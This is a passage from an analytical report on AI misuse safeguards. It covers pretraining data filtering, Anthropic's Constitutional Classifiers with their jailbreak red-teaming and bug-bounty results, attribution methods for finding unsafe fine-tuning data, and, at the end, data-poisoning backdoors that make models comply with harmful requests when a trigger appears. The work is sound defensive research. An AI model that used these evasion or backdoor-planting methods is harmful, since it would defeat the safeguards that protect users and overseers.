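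Filtering also produces one model for everybody, including researchers who need the missing subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument" for this reason. The article describes GRAM, a method that Roland and colleagues developed with Anthropic's help. GRAM adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject and steers what the model learns about that subject into it. The developer can then delete the module for the public and keep it for vetted users. GRAM came close to filtering in most tests and did better when half of the labels were missing, scoring 0.60 against 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). Anthropic has not used it in any of its production models. Dividing up a model cannot cleanly separate a dangerous skill from ordinary science if both depend on the same knowledge.

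The evidence also depends heavily on multiple-choice questions. A low WMDP score shows that a model cannot recall certain facts, but it is little evidence of whether the model could help someone plan an experiment or find out why one had failed. The test is better at showing that filtering failed than that it worked, because a filtered model that still does well has either kept the knowledge or learned to exploit the answer options. Rathi and Radford's open-ended questions are closer to real use, but they are about everyday medicine.

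Like screening in general, these filters can only target harms that someone has named in advance. Anthropic's researchers wrote a definition of weapons content, O'Brien and colleagues began with a collection of papers on dual-use biology, and Rathi and Radford had to decide what counts as medicine. Casper and colleagues also ask whether a model could develop unsafe abilities from individually harmless texts, and point out that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run.

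Tracing methods may help with part of this problem. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for tokens *about* medicine, although the aim is to remove tokens that make the model *better* at it, some of which may look harmless. *Bergson* (2026) describes a small test of filtering tokens by their estimated effect on the model. Its developers fine-tuned a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, mostly from documents on dual-use biology, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Filtering tokens by these scores raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering at random. The developers still needed a set of questions about the danger to compute the scores.

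## Screening prompts and answers in a released model

A filter on pretraining text acts once, before anyone uses the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also screen each prompt when it arrives and each answer while the model writes it. Screening gives little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and run it without the screen.

Anthropic has published detailed results for a system of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in January 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor a year later. Both versions are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

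### From written rules to training examples

The developers start with a *constitution*, here a list of plain-English rules about what to block and what to allow. The published example, about chemical weapons, restricts subjects such as acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals and permits subjects such as household chemicals and school chemistry. It also permits harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, presumably so that the classifiers learn to flag one subject rather than harm in general.

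A language model without the usual refusal training then writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the examples for variety, and have a model invent new attempts to get around the safeguards. They add ordinary harmless material collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. Finally, they fine-tune language models on all of this to act as classifiers. Anthropic later tried the same kind of classifier on pretraining text.

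If a new danger comes up, the developers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. But changing a pretraining filter has no effect until somebody pretrains another model.

### Stopping an answer partway

The first version has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the model replies. The output classifier reads only the answer, so it can catch harmful content however the user asked for it. The input classifier also blocks prompts that try to get around the output classifier. On a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

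Users usually see an answer while the model is still writing it. Moderation classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard normally judge a complete text, so the developer would have to hold the answer back until the end or risk showing something harmful. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier instead gives a new score after every token. The score estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful, given the part that exists so far. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

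$$\lambda\, L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y,\, p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens and BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The term $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. When the classifier is in use, the system stops the answer at the first token where $p_t$ exceeds the threshold.

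The system cannot resume an answer after stopping it, so one high score is enough to end the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and four successive tokens would score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The answer ends at the third token, and the later 0.3 makes no difference. To match this behavior, the researchers gradually change the training target from each token's own score to the highest score so far.

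An output classifier can stop an answer too late, after harmful text has already appeared. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on 10,000 answers that the model had given under attack, and it blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer that the output classifier blocked, they used a language model to judge whether the text before the stop was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the answers, compared with the 3.3% that the system never blocked. During the human tests, a software error also sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

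Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested how well an ordinary classifier judges unfinished text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge complete answers, and its F1 score, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, was 0.93. When the model judged the same kind of answers token by token, the score fell to 0.79. The model still caught 98% of the harmful answers, but about a third of the answers it stopped were harmless.

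A monitor trained on labels for individual words as well as whole answers scored 0.97, and needed on average only the first 18% of an answer. It stops an answer after $k$ harmful tokens. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from 0.99 to 0.91. The test answers came from existing datasets and an uncensored model, not from people trying to defeat the monitor, so an attacker would probably evade it more often.

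### The first version's results

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype, which 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on nearly every question in a subject. No attack in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to release.

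The improved system refused far fewer requests than the prototype, but the researchers tested it mainly with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. The refusal figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and applies to the chemical weapons rules alone. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 2025 paper therefore shows strong resistance to human attackers in the prototype, but few false refusals only in the improved system.

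Most of the added compute was used to process prompts. The average conversation in the researchers' sample had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, and the classifiers had to process all of it a second time.

The paper also has a simple calculation of why blocking only some answers may be enough. Suppose a weapons project takes 50 steps, and an unguarded model gives a 95% chance of success at each. Based on the most successful participant, an attacker facing the classifiers gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one 40% of the time, which gives a 50% chance of success. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls by a factor of

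$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000.$$

The paper's simulation gives a median factor of about 100,000. This result depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. If the attacker can notice a failure and retry once with the same odds, the chances of success at each step rise to 0.9975 and 0.947, and the factor drops to about 13. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and acknowledge that people can recover from some errors by asking again.

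Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* later counted one universal jailbreak against the first version, found in a bug bounty.

### A second version that reads both sides

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. "Yes, that dose is enough" could answer a question about treating a headache or about poisoning someone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older design.

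To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front. It reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. A flag at this stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can wrongly flag many exchanges without causing refusals. It needs about a third as much compute as the large one. If running the large classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.33 and the second takes 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, which made it the obvious part to replace.

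The first stage of the final system is a probe on the guarded model's activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

Training the probe is harder than it sounds, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words and only one of them turn harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, and weight that token's loss by

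$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'})}.$$

A token with an average score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Averaging the scores also keeps one odd token from stopping an answer.

In a month of real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so about 99% of the flagged exchanges went through. The two stages seem to make partly different mistakes, since on stored attacks the probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

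| System | Compute (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The saving in compute is large, with Anthropic reporting that the final system adds roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different rules and different samples of traffic. In the 2026 paper's comparison, refusals fell by about a third from the older design, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

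A refusal rate of 0.05% means one refusal in every 2,000 exchanges. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, but most are mistakes if real attempts to get help with a weapon are much rarer than one in 2,000. The mistakes are also unevenly distributed. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

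The failure counts behind the table's last column are small. A serious failure is an attack that gets more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 on the final system, over about 1,700 hours. At the older rate they would have found three or four, so one failure is only weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the later tests used different questions and rewards.

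No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with a small and a large classifier, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. The 2026 tests still improve on those in the first paper, because people attacked a system with a refusal rate low enough for release.

### What a block leaves unchanged

The classifiers are easy to add because they require no change to the model's own training. For the same reason, the model keeps the same knowledge and the same tendency to comply as before. Anyone who steals its parameters, or reaches it by a route the classifiers do not cover, can use it without any screening.

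The score measures how harmful the text looks, so a block also doesn't show why the model would have complied. Very different causes could produce the same text. For example, the SFT data may contain many detailed answers to technical questions, or the preference data may mark compliant answers as accepted, and the right repair depends on the cause.

Logs of blocked exchanges can provide starting points for tracing harmful answers to training data. A logged prompt and its harmful answer can serve as the test example for an influence function, and a large collection of such pairs may show which kinds of request the model handles badly.

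Turning logs into usable test cases takes some work. When the input classifier blocks a prompt, there is no answer, so the developer has to run the prompt without the classifiers to see whether the model would have complied. When the system stops an answer partway, the log may contain little of the harmful part. Many flags will be false. The worst cases, in which nothing stopped the answer, are not among the blocked exchanges. Some may turn up among the exchanges that the probe sent to the second classifier, which cleared them, and others in deliberate attack tests.

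Developers can more easily use failures to repair the screen than to repair the model. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the rules whenever tests reveal a weakness. In preliminary experiments, they tried fine-tuning the model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code. This was one reason they turned to classifiers.

Li and colleagues had more success, using their monitor's scores to decide which tokens of a rejected answer DPO should penalise. This improved the model's harmlessness ratings over ordinary DPO in four of five categories. In the fifth, physical harm, the rating was 3.9 out of 10, down from 5.7 with ordinary DPO and the same as before either kind of training.

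### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

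Separately from the release pause, Anthropic is delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

The published tests of the second version used eight weapons questions, and the final system was tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are limited evidence about newer models or other kinds of misuse, such as hacking. The classifiers do not remove a model's abilities, so an attack that gets past them can do more harm when the model is more capable. A failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable one.

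## Screening and tracing compared on the same contaminated training set

Moderation classifiers can check a fine-tuning dataset as well as a conversation. A company that trains a model on its users' chats, or lets customers upload their own training examples, may take in a few harmful examples among thousands of ordinary ones. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* compares screening and tracing in this situation. The researchers planted known harmful examples in a harmless dataset and measured how many each method found. They circulated a first version in February 2025, with a method called DABUF, and presented a revised method, Denoised Representation Attribution, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The set-up and scores below come from the 2025 experiments with DABUF.

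### Planting the unsafe examples

The harmless part of the training set was 41,573 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset. In one experiment, the researchers added 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, which collects real users' exchanges with a chatbot. In another, they added 65 from XSTest-Response, a set of labelled answers to the XSTest prompts. Each unsafe example is a harmful request with an answer that complies with it.

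They also mixed in 127 or 121 examples of a harmful request followed by a refusal. Developers use these to make a model safer, so a filter that removes them may do damage. The refusals also make the search harder, because a refusal and an unsafe answer can be about exactly the same subject.

Unsafe examples made up 97 of the 41,797 training examples (0.23%) in the ToxicChat experiment and 65 of 41,759 (0.16%) in the other. The 2025 version gives the rate as below 0.025%, which is probably a misplaced decimal point, since both rates are below 0.25%. A screen that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would flag about 417 of them here, and would correctly flag at most 97 unsafe ones.

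### The screens

OpenAI's Moderation API is an online service that gives a text a probability for each of 11 kinds of harm, and the researchers used the highest as the text's score. Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and predicts separately whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. All three work on any dataset, without access to the model the developer will train.

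*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is also a screen, although it uses gradients. It pairs each prompt with the one-word answer "Sure" and computes the gradient of a language model's loss on that answer. The researchers noticed that harmful prompts produce similar gradients in certain parts of the model, while harmless prompts produce different ones. To find those parts, they split the weight matrices of Llama 2 7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns and compared the gradients of two harmful and two harmless prompts. They kept the 12% or so of rows and 3.5% of columns that separated the two kinds most clearly. A new prompt's score is the average similarity between its gradient and the harmful prompts' gradients in those rows and columns.

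GradSafe needs only four example prompts and no training. On ToxicChat prompts, it reached an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 0.52 for the first Llama Guard and 0.25 for the Moderation API. However, it does not use the real answer, so it cannot distinguish harmful requests that were refused from those that were granted. This is a serious weakness when the training set contains both.

### Gradient similarity

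DABUF starts from a small *target set* of unsafe examples and looks for training examples that would push the model in the same direction. If $g_T$ is the gradient of the loss on the target set and $g_z$ the gradient on a training example $z$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(z)=\cos(g_T,g_z)=\frac{g_T\cdot g_z}{\lVert g_T\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}.$$

A score near 1 means a training step on $z$ would make the unsafe target answers more likely. A score near 0 means it would hardly affect them, and a negative score means it would make them less likely. The researchers rank the whole training set by this score and remove the top $K$ examples.

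The cosine leaves out the influence function's inverse Hessian, which saves a great deal of computation. It also ignores the gradients' lengths. In the earlier example with two parameters, training example A scored higher under the plain product and B scored higher under the influence function, but the cosine is 0.71 for both.

Most of the machinery comes from *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data that will teach a model a particular skill. LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the data. It uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so the gradients are less than 2% of their usual size for a 7-billion-parameter model. It saves a copy of the model, $\theta_i$, after each pass through this data, and adds up the similarities over the copies:

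$$\text{LESS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_i\,\cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z;\theta_i)\bigr).$$

Here $z'$ is the target example, $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. $\Gamma$ is the step that the Adam optimiser would take, and it replaces the plain training gradient. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains that developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using a record of earlier gradients.

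A practical reason to use cosines is that they ignore the size of the gradients. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and *QLESS* (2025) notes that short texts tend to have larger gradients as a result. Ranking by plain dot products would therefore put short texts near the top regardless of their content.

Even LoRA gradients are too long to store for every example, so LESS and DABUF multiply each one by a fixed random matrix that shrinks it to 8,192 numbers. This projection roughly preserves the angles between vectors, with a typical error of about 0.01 in the cosine. At two bytes per number, the full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, while the projected one takes up 16 kilobytes.

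*LESSER* (2026), a newer variant, saves more by using only the gradient of the model's output layer and projecting that gradient's two factors separately, so it never has to build the full gradient. When tested on selecting data for multilingual question answering, it came within 0.9 points of LESS or beat it on two models, but trailed by 3.1 to 4.4 points on two others when choosing only 1,000 examples. The test did not involve unsafe data.

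### Why long answers blur the score

The DABUF paper found that tracing from an unsafe answer the model had given often worked badly when the answer was long. Most of the tokens in such an answer are harmless. A jailbroken model may surround a few sentences of dangerous instructions with a polite opening, some background and a closing remark, and all of those tokens contribute to the gradient.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 10 are unsafe. Let every unsafe token have a gradient of length 1 in one direction, and every harmless token a gradient of length 1 at right angles to it. The average gradient is then 0.1 in the unsafe direction and 0.9 in the harmless one. Its cosine with a purely unsafe training example is

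$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.9^2}}\approx 0.11,$$

while its cosine with an entirely harmless conversation is 0.99. The harmless conversation ranks far higher. The researchers found that unsafe tokens in fact have stronger gradients than harmless ones, but this may not be enough. If they were three times as strong in this example, the first cosine would rise only to 0.32.

DABUF avoids the problem by using a different target. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 200 examples in the whole training set, and the researchers checked these by hand to remove the false flags. The confirmed examples became the target set. Their answers still contain harmless words, but they are real instances of what the developer wants to find, and they include none of the model's own rambling.

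The 2026 version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from the neutral ones needed to write fluent language, such as stop words and harmless facts. It reduces the effect of the neutral tokens in both the target and the training examples before comparing them. The method works with activations as well as gradients. In the 100-token example, dropping 80 of the 90 harmless tokens would raise the cosine with the unsafe example from 0.11 to 0.71. Yu and colleagues similarly found that most of the evidence in a document is in a few tokens. The 2026 paper reports that denoising significantly improves attribution and outperforms the best existing methods, which are mostly moderation classifiers.

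Classifier developers also have to work out which tokens are critical. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one solution, which the developers used to label training data for a moderation model. They cut an unsafe answer off at each token and had a language model continue it several times. If many continuations were unsafe and an LLM judge agreed that the text so far was already unsafe, they marked that token as the point where the harm begins. They also labelled everything after it as unsafe. If labels like these were used to choose which tokens contribute to the gradient, they could exclude a harmless opening but not harmless words later in the answer.

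### What each method found

The researchers scored each ranking by the *area under the precision-recall curve*, or AUPRC. One can think of it as the average of the precision measured at each unsafe example in the ranked list. If there are two unsafe examples and they rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the base rate, roughly 0.002 here, and even the weakest method in the comparison did far better than that.

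| Method | ToxicChat: AUPRC | ToxicChat: unsafe examples in top 100 | XSTest-Response: AUPRC | XSTest-Response: unsafe examples in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | 0.12 | 16 | 0.12 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.30 | 33 | 0.83 | 57 |
| WildGuard | 0.45 | 46 | 0.86 | 59 |
| GradSafe | 0.31 | 46 | 0.47 | 45 |
| DABUF with Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 51 | 0.74 | 57 |
| DABUF with Gemma 2 9B | 0.49 | 52 | 0.64 | 53 |

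DABUF did best on ToxicChat, and WildGuard did best on XSTest-Response. The researchers say WildGuard did well because XSTest-Response contains the explicit kind of harm that moderation classifiers train on. WildGuard's developers also released XSTest-Response in the same paper as WildGuard, which probably gave it an advantage. ToxicChat is messier, and every method missed nearly half or more of its unsafe examples.

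DABUF's lead on ToxicChat is probably smaller than it looks. Its target examples came from the training set, and recall counts every unsafe example in that set, apparently including those a person had already confirmed. Llama Guard's top 100 contained 33 of the unsafe ToxicChat examples before DABUF computed any gradients, so many of DABUF's 51 may have been known in advance. On XSTest-Response, Llama Guard and DABUF with Llama 3 both found 57, so the gradients may have added very little.

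The classifiers' results did not get the human check. If a person had read WildGuard's top 100 for ToxicChat, the developer could have removed the 46 unsafe examples and kept the other 54. A more informative comparison would have given each method the same amount of human reading and counted what it found beyond that.

The researchers acknowledge that the planted examples in each experiment also came from a single source. The examples therefore resemble one another, which helps any method that searches for similar data. The researchers also warn that an attacker might be able to hide unsafe data by manipulating influence estimates.

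### Mistaking refusals for harm

In July 2025, Jiao, Pan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with DABUF's, published a broader comparison. *DATE-LM* is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on several tasks, including finding unsafe training examples. For that task, they planted 97 examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response or 70 from JailbreakBench among 10,000 UltraChat conversations. The targets were 10 to 30 held-out examples from the same source, so no method got credit for finding its own targets. They ran each test twice, once with only ordinary conversations as the harmless data and once with 66 to 121 refusals added.

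| Method | Average AUPRC without refusals | Average AUPRC with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Moderation API | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but they made all the similarity-based methods perform much worse. The worst case was LESS on JailbreakBench with the 8-billion-parameter model, where adding 100 refusals cut the score from 0.77 to 0.11. When Jiao and colleagues looked at the 100 top-ranked examples, many were refusals. They conclude that attribution methods respond strongly to similar style even when the intent differs. An answer that explains how to spread genocide denial and one that declines to do so share a subject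 and much of their vocabulary, which is evidently enough for these methods to rate them as similar.

GradSafe's scores in the two settings are identical to three decimal places on all three datasets. This is odd, because adding dozens of harmful requests to the pool should lower the precision of a tool that doesn't examine the answers. The benchmark's version may work differently from the original, or the figures may have been carried over from one setting to the other.

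The simplest similarity method compares the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each text and needs no gradients. It did well when there were no refusals, scoring 0.99 with the largest model, above every classifier. Jiao and colleagues do not count it as attribution, because it does not estimate how an example affects training.

The gradient methods are also slow. LESS took 9 GPU-hours to score about 10,000 examples for the 8-billion-parameter model, which took about 24 GPU-hours to train. EK-FAC took 12 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, three times as long as training it, and could not run on the 8-billion-parameter model in this set-up.

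### Retraining on the filtered data

The purpose of finding unsafe examples is to make the model safer, so both groups removed the top-ranked examples and trained again. DABUF's developers removed 100 examples and then tested with held-out harmful prompts, 30 for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. The table shows how many of these prompts got an unsafe answer.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B: ToxicChat (of 30) | Llama 3 8B: XSTest (of 20) | Gemma 2 9B: ToxicChat (of 30) | Gemma 2 9B: XSTest (of 20) |
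|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated set | 28 | 10 | 27 | 20 |
| UltraChat only | 20 | 0 | 25 | 14 |
| Filtered by Moderation API | 29 | 5 | 27 | 9 |
| Filtered by GradSafe | 28 | 5 | 26 | 12 |
| Filtered by Llama Guard 3 | 27 | 10 | 27 | 6 |
| Filtered by WildGuard | 27 | 3 | 24 | 4 |
| Filtered by DABUF | 26 | 1 | 20 | 3 |

DABUF came first in every column, but it beat WildGuard by only one, two, four and one prompts. With Llama 3 and ToxicChat, it removed about half of the unsafe examples, and the model still gave unsafe answers to 26 of 30 prompts, down from 28. Much of that failure did not come from the planted data, since the same model gave unsafe answers to 20 of the prompts after training on UltraChat alone.

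Gemma ended up safer after DABUF's filtering than after training on UltraChat alone, probably because the filtered set still contained refusals, which the UltraChat-only set never had. Wrongly removing harmless examples can therefore matter as much as correctly removing harmful ones. If the 49 harmless examples in DABUF's top 100 for ToxicChat had all been refusals, removing them would have cut well over a third of the refusals from the training set.

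Llama Guard and DABUF each removed 100 training examples for Llama 3, including 57 unsafe ones from XSTest-Response. After retraining, the model gave 10 unsafe answers with Llama Guard's removals and 1 with DABUF's. Llama Guard may have removed more refusals or missed the most harmful examples, or the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs. The comparison did not repeat the training or test the removal of 100 random examples, so there is no way to tell which explanation is correct.

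Jiao and colleagues removed each method's 30 top-ranked examples from the sets without refusals and retrained three models on each of three datasets. An LLM judge graded the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got a 5. In all nine cases, removing the examples picked by LESS gave a lower success rate than removing those picked by WildGuard, GradSafe or activation similarity. For the 8-billion-parameter model and XSTest-Response, the success rate was 86% before any removal, 86% after removing WildGuard's picks and 72% after removing LESS's picks.

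WildGuard ranked unsafe examples better than LESS did on both ToxicChat and XSTest-Response, yet removing the examples LESS selected helped more than removing WildGuard's. This result is the best evidence for tracing in either paper. An example can be plainly unsafe and still have little effect on the model, perhaps because the model already behaves that way. A classifier cannot detect this, but gradients carry some information about it.

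These figures call for caution. Each is an average over five rounds of answers, which does not reduce the noise from training, and that noise seems to be large. With the 8-billion-parameter model and JailbreakBench, similarity of activations identified unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet removing the 30 examples it ranked highest raised the attack success rate from 60% to 74%. The reported percentages are also consistent with test sets of 30, 10 and 30 prompts, the same sizes as the sets of target examples. If these were the same prompts, LESS was removing the training data most similar to the test prompts, an advantage that WildGuard did not have.

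### Gender bias

DABUF's second task was one for which moderation classifiers mostly have no category. The training data consisted of short biographies labelled with the person's occupation. To 10,000 ordinary pairs of biography and occupation, the researchers added 150 biased ones, about 1.5% of the total. They then tested the model on biographies of physicians, and measured bias as

$$\text{gap}=\text{share of men correctly labelled}-\text{share of women correctly labelled}.$$

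A gap of 0.16 means the model recognises male physicians 16 percentage points more often than female ones. The planted data raised the gap from 0.04 to 0.16 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.02 to 0.08 in Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers used 50 of the model's own biased answers as the target set. These answers name an occupation and little else, so they contain few neutral words that would add noise to the gradient, and the researchers did not need Llama Guard or a human check. DABUF's top 100 contained 61 of the 150 biased examples with Llama and 67 with Gemma. Ada3, a general-purpose tool that compares texts by meaning, found 50.

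Retraining after DABUF's removals brought Gemma's gap back down to 0.02. Llama's fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, although the filter had removed about two fifths of the biased examples. Filtering with Ada3 lowered Gemma's gap to 0.04 but raised Llama's from 0.16 to 0.28. The researchers suspect that Ada3 removed unbiased biographies along with biased ones because they are about the same things, and that the model needed some of the removed examples. Noise could also account for part of this, since there is only one result for each model and method.

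### Whether this counts as tracing

DABUF's developers describe it as post-hoc attribution, in contrast to the pre-hoc moderation of classifiers and GradSafe. The description fits their work on gender bias, where they began with biased answers from a trained model and looked for the training data that led to them.

In the jailbreaking experiments, by contrast, the search began with training examples that Llama Guard had flagged and a person had confirmed, so nobody needed to see the finished model misbehave. The method finds other examples with gradients similar to those of the known unsafe ones. A developer could do that before the main training run, using a briefly trained copy of the model as LESS does, so in practice the method is screening with an unusual score, gradient similarity. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), a paper on cleaning fine-tuning data, likewise discusses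 DABUF together with GradSafe and other ways to filter a dataset.

Much of tracing's appeal is that it does not depend on a predefined list of harms. But if a classifier supplies the target examples, a harm it doesn't recognise never gets into the target set. Gradient similarity may then find more varied examples of a familiar harm, but it is unlikely to find an unfamiliar one. Tracing is probably most useful when the target comes from outside the list, such as from a user's report or a chance discovery in the data.

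Jiao and colleagues also tested searches that start from an observed failure. Instead of known unsafe examples, they used as targets the worst answers from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the contaminated data. The score for gradient similarity fell from 1.000 to 0.003 on JailbreakBench and from 0.647 to 0.006 on XSTest-Response. Unsafe examples made up about 0.7% of both training sets, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.007. EK-FAC did no better on these two datasets. On ToxicChat, the scores stayed near 0.10, which is about ten times better than chance but still poor. The benchmark therefore uses known unsafe examples as its targets throughout.

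One small model is weak evidence for a general conclusion. The biography task shows that a model's own answers can work as targets when they are short. When an unsafe answer is long, a developer who has nothing else to work from would first need to isolate the words that make it unsafe or find a similar training example some other way.

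## Harmful training data that looks harmless

The unsafe examples in the ToxicChat and XSTest-Response experiments contained openly harmful text that a moderation classifier could look for. Other training data can make a model less safe without containing any harmful sentences. Attackers plant some of this data, some is ordinary fine-tuning data, and some is generated by another model and carries that model's traits.

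### A few hundred planted documents

A *backdoor* is a behaviour, planted through training data, that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger word or phrase. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

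The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

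At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and the rise exceeded 200 in models trained with 250 or more planted documents.

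The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

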